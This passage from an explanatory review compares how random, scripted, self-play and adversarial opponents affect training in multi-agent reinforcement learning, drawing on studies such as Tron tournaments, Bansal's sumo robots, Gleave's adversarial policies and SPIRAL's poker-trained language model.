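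| 5 | Pool of 16 copies, replaced at 80% wins |
| 6 | Latest copy, replaced at 80% wins |
| 7 | Pool of 16 copies, replaced at 50% wins |
| 8 | Fully random players |
| 9 | Pool of 4 copies, replaced at 80% wins |
| 10–12 | None (the three scripts themselves) |

The agent trained against random players placed eighth out of twelve, which makes random training look better than it was, because the bottom three players were untrained scripts. Only one of the nine trained agents did worse. Still, the agent had learned something useful, since it ranked above all three scripts.

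Poor coverage is a likely reason for its low rank. A random player that chooses evenly between going straight, left and right takes about 20 moves on average to make three identical turns in a row, at which point it runs into its own trail if it has not already hit something else. An agent whose opponents crash this early gets little practice at the late stage of the game, when trails fill the board and players try to cut each other off. The agent may also have learned to wait for its opponents to crash, which would be the reliance on blunders described earlier. The ranking alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

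It is less clear why training against scripted opponents worked better than self-play. One possible reason is that the scripts also played in the tournament. An agent trained against a script faced at least one of the three scripts in about two-thirds of its tournament games, so its training had partly prepared it for them. The experiment also does not show that a small amount of randomness helped, because no agent trained against a script without added random actions. Shmakov and colleagues trained one agent per method and call their analysis preliminary.

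### Self-play that lost to a random player

Leaving out random opponents can also produce a weak policy. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) built a game in which two players move around a 10-by-10 grid and paint each square they stand on. A player can also spend a move locking its current square so the opponent can never take it. The player with more squares after 250 steps wins.

Singh's first agent trained for 84,000 episodes and then won only 26.8 per cent of games against a player that chose every move at random. This failure is weak evidence about self-play, because the program had five faults. For example, the agent received a bonus for all its locked squares again at every step, and this bonus outweighed every other reward.

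After correcting the faults, Singh trained two agents against each other. One of them won 73.5 per cent of games against the random player after 8,000 episodes, but only 21.6 per cent after 12,000. Throughout this decline, it kept winning about half its games against its training partner, so the usual measure of progress in self-play did not show the problem. Singh attributes the decline to each agent adapting so closely to the other that it could no longer cope with other opponents.

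Singh remedied this by replacing the partner's moves with random ones in 20 per cent of training episodes, and repeated the training ten times. After 12,000 episodes, the agents won an average of 77.1 per cent of games against the random player, ranging from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. The decline without random opponents comes from a single training run, but even the worst of the ten runs with random opponents did far better than that run.

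Against a random opponent, agents trained partly against random play did much better than agents trained by pure self-play. Both the objective and the coverage explanations fit this result, with the usual roles of the learned and random opponents reversed. The learned opponent was the wrong one to prepare for, and games against it had apparently stopped producing the positions that a random player creates. The test opponent was the same random player that Singh had mixed into training, so the results do not show that the mixture also prepared the agents better for skilled opponents. They also do not show how an agent trained only against random play would have done.

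Practice against random players was also not enough by itself. Singh trained two more agents with the same mixture, each without one of the other corrections. The first received board positions and the step count on very different numerical scales and won 12.6 per cent of games against the random player. The second learned from plain discounted returns over the whole game and won 9.6 per cent. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward at the end of a 250-step game has about 8 per cent of its weight at the first move, so this agent had little information about which early moves were good. Both agents had met random play in a fifth of their games and still lost to it about nine times in ten. The training-signal explanation fits their failure better than poor coverage does, although the random opponent did not cause the failure.

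### How far back to go for past opponents

Self-play can also include near-random opponents without anyone programming them, because the earliest copies of an agent have hardly learned anything. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, studied how many of these old copies to use. They trained simulated robots in several contests, including a form of sumo in which each robot tries to knock the other over or push it out of a ring. One version used humanoids and another used four-legged robots called ants.

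In each practice match, the protagonist faced a copy of itself from some stretch of its training history. After 3,000 rounds, for example, a protagonist that used the latest half of its history would face copies from rounds 1,500 to 3,000. Bansal and colleagues then matched the resulting agents against each other. The table gives average results, and the remaining matches were draws.

| Source of opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
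|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half of history | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Choosing opponents from the whole training history, including the earliest versions, worked best for ants but poorly for humanoids. The humanoid trained this way lost about as often as the one trained only against its latest copy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving randomly in a small ring is still a good opponent, whereas a humanoid moving randomly cannot stand and loses within a few steps.

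This explanation concerns coverage. A match against a humanoid that falls over by itself contains almost no wrestling, so the protagonist spends training time without learning anything it needs. The same reasoning can explain why the results for Tron and Territory Paint Wars differ. A random Tron player soon crashes, but a random painter cannot be knocked out, so it keeps painting and locking squares for all 250 steps. A designer can check this in advance by having a random player play a beginner and seeing how long the game lasts. However, the comparison between humanoids and ants appears to rest on one trained agent for each row and body, so some of the differences may be luck.

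Old copies of one agent may still be too similar to each other. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, policies did well against particular opponents but badly against opponents trained from a different random seed. Training three agents together, with opponents drawn from all three and their histories, produced a clearly stronger humanoid wrestler. It made little difference for ant-shaped agents, perhaps because they behaved much alike even when trained separately.

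Random variation in the game itself hindered learning in a penalty shootout between two humanoids. When the positions of the ball and the players varied widely from the start of training, the kicker never learned to kick. Without variation, it learned to kick the ball from only one position. Gradually increasing the variation solved both problems. The kicker trained with full variation had not found the best policy for varied positions, which would at least involve kicking the ball. Bansal and colleagues attribute this failure to the learner having too much to explore at once.

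They also made a rare comparison between an agent trained in a contest and one trained alone. They put a humanoid sumo wrestler and a humanoid trained to walk into simulated wind, which was new to both. At the lowest wind force, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500 and the walker for 179. At the highest, the averages were 123 and 95. Practice against a learned opponent seems to have improved balance, but the walker is not a proper no-adversary baseline because it had trained to move forwards, while the wrestler had trained to stay on its feet in a ring.

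### Learned opponents that only look random

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. These agents had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new adversary to beat it, using 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the agent's training.

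In one contest, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the new adversary won 86 per cent without standing up. It fell to the ground, lay in contorted positions and moved its limbs with no apparent purpose. The runner then fell over without being touched.

The learned blocker's movements look random to an observer, but a blocker that actually moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games, as did one that did not move at all. In an undated replication, Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the runner won 98.4 per cent of games against a random blocker and 30.1 per cent against a learned one.

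The adversary won by influencing what the runner saw. When Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position, it won 99 per cent of games against the adversary. Against the normal blocker it did worse than before, losing 78 per cent of games, because seeing an ordinary opponent helps.

The random blocker was also unfamiliar to the runner. Gleave and colleagues measured how unusual the activity in the runner's network was, and found it only slightly less unusual against the random blocker than against the adversary. Yet the runner coped with the random blocker but not with the adversary. This strengthens the coverage explanation and makes it more precise. Random moves can take a protagonist into states it has seldom seen, but most of those states are harmless. The adversary found particular body positions that made the runner fall, and random movement almost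 never produced them.

Random and motionless opponents did much better in the penalty shootout, where they won 30 to 50 per cent of games as goalkeepers. But a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, as long as it stays near the goal. In the replication, three kickers scored against a motionless goalkeeper in only 41 to 61 per cent of games. Many of the kickers' failures were therefore not caused by the goalkeeper's movements.

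The attack was much less successful against ants than against humanoids in sumo, and in the replication it did not work against ants at all. Gleave and colleagues think that an opponent with more joints has more ways to produce confusing observations.

Further training against the adversary cut its win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner largely forgot how to get past a normal blocker. Training against a random choice of the adversary or the normal blocker reduced this forgetting, but the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48 per cent before the further training. New adversaries trained against either retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had. They now lay down where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that the training had removed the original weakness and left others.

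None of the runners had trained against a purely random opponent, so the experiment does not measure the effect of such training. But it shows that surviving random play is weak evidence of robustness in contests. Shi and colleagues found the same with random pushes on a walking robot.

### A language model that learned poker

Random opposition failed for a different reason when the protagonist was a language model. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, to play Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards in which players bet on who holds the higher card. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its move in a required format. It received a reward only at the end of the game, and a player could lose by making an invalid move.

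The researchers mainly wanted to know whether playing poker would improve the model's reasoning elsewhere, so they also tested the model on mathematics and general reasoning problems. They compared four kinds of opponent over 400 training steps: a program that played random valid moves, two fixed language models (Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite), and the model itself as it improved.

Self-play gave the best scores, about 40 per cent in mathematics and 45 per cent in general reasoning. Training against Gemini, the better of the two fixed models, gave scores 5 and 3 percentage points lower. Training against the random player led to what Liu and colleagues call "complete collapse".

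They attribute the collapse to a "curse of turns". The random player chose poor moves but never invalid ones, so the model had to write a valid move on every turn to earn any reward. It had not yet learned to do this.

A made-up example shows how quickly this becomes difficult. Suppose the model writes a valid move 60 per cent of the time and needs ten moves to finish a game. It completes all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about once in 165 games, and then it still has to win. Now suppose that its opponent also makes an invalid move on 20 per cent of its turns and that the first invalid move loses. If the model goes first, the opponent makes the first mistake in about

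(0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.23

of games, so the model earns a reward in nearly a quarter of them. In self-play, both sides make mistakes equally often, and almost every game has a winner to learn from.

The training-signal explanation comes closest to this case, although the reward was scarce rather than noisy. The case resembles the earlier example of a task that gives a reward only after ten correct steps in a row. The objective explanation does not fit, because even a policy that was best only against random play would have needed to make valid moves. A shortage of rare failures was not the problem either, since the model failed constantly and hardly ever succeeded. A small reward for each valid move might have prevented the collapse, even with the same random opponent.

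The curse of turns may not fully explain the collapse. Against Gemini, the model won no games at step 16 either, and Liu and colleagues report no effective learning before step 128. Yet it was winning 37.5 per cent of games by that step and 62.5 per cent by step 384, so a model that won no games early on could still learn. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have made just enough invalid moves to get the learning started, but they do not report how many it made. They also did not train a model on the same format without an opponent, so we cannot tell how much of the collapse was due to random play and how much to a reward that the model could not yet reach.

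Self-play had a signal problem of its own. The same model played both sides, and one side may have an advantage, for example because it moves first in tic-tac-toe. Part of every result then reflects the side and not the quality of play. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by keeping a running average b of the results R for each game and side, and training on the difference:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, and A = R − b.

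If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and the first player wins 60 per cent of games, the first player's average score is 0.2. Subtracting this average makes a win count as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. A learning opponent can therefore also make a language model worse if the training signal is poor.

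### Choosing an opponent of suitable strength

The win rates in the poker study also show how an opponent's strength affects learning. Throughout training, the model won between 50 and 52 per cent of games against a recent copy of itself. Gemini was the wrong difficulty at first and, because it did not change, gradually became too easy to exploit. Rutherford and colleagues' score for choosing levels favours tasks in which the protagonist succeeds about half the time, as the model did against its copy.

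A practice partner needs to be beatable, but it must also put the learner in the situations that other opponents will create. Singh's agents were evenly matched, winning about half their games against each other, while they were losing the ability to beat a random player.

In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents choose their own opponents. The agents wrote programs to play 12 games from a university programming competition. Between matches, an agent studied the results and revised its program, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. This is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but the agents faced the same question of whom to practise against.

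Each agent could request 128 matches against opponents of its choice, with detailed replays, and 16 evaluations against the full pool of human-written programs. The pools contained 44 to 323 programs. Yang and colleagues found that the choice of opponents and the detailed feedback both helped the programs improve. The strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, placed first in six of the 12 games.

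A plausible reason why choosing opponents helps is that an agent can play more often against those that expose its weaknesses. Suppose 10 of 323 programs can expose a particular weakness. An agent that draws its opponents at random will meet one of them about four times in 128 matches. An agent that recognises the weakness in a replay can request those opponents again and test each repair against them. No agent in the study trained against players that made random moves, so the results do not show how a random adversary would have compared.

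The results also show why an agent should keep its earlier versions. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, an agent based on the model GLM-5.3 improved its program from 41st place to second. Two of its revisions dropped the program to 46th and 43rd, and the agent went back to its best version before trying something else. In three other games, the same model's programs improved at first and then plateaued for long periods, even though the agent could choose its opponents freely.
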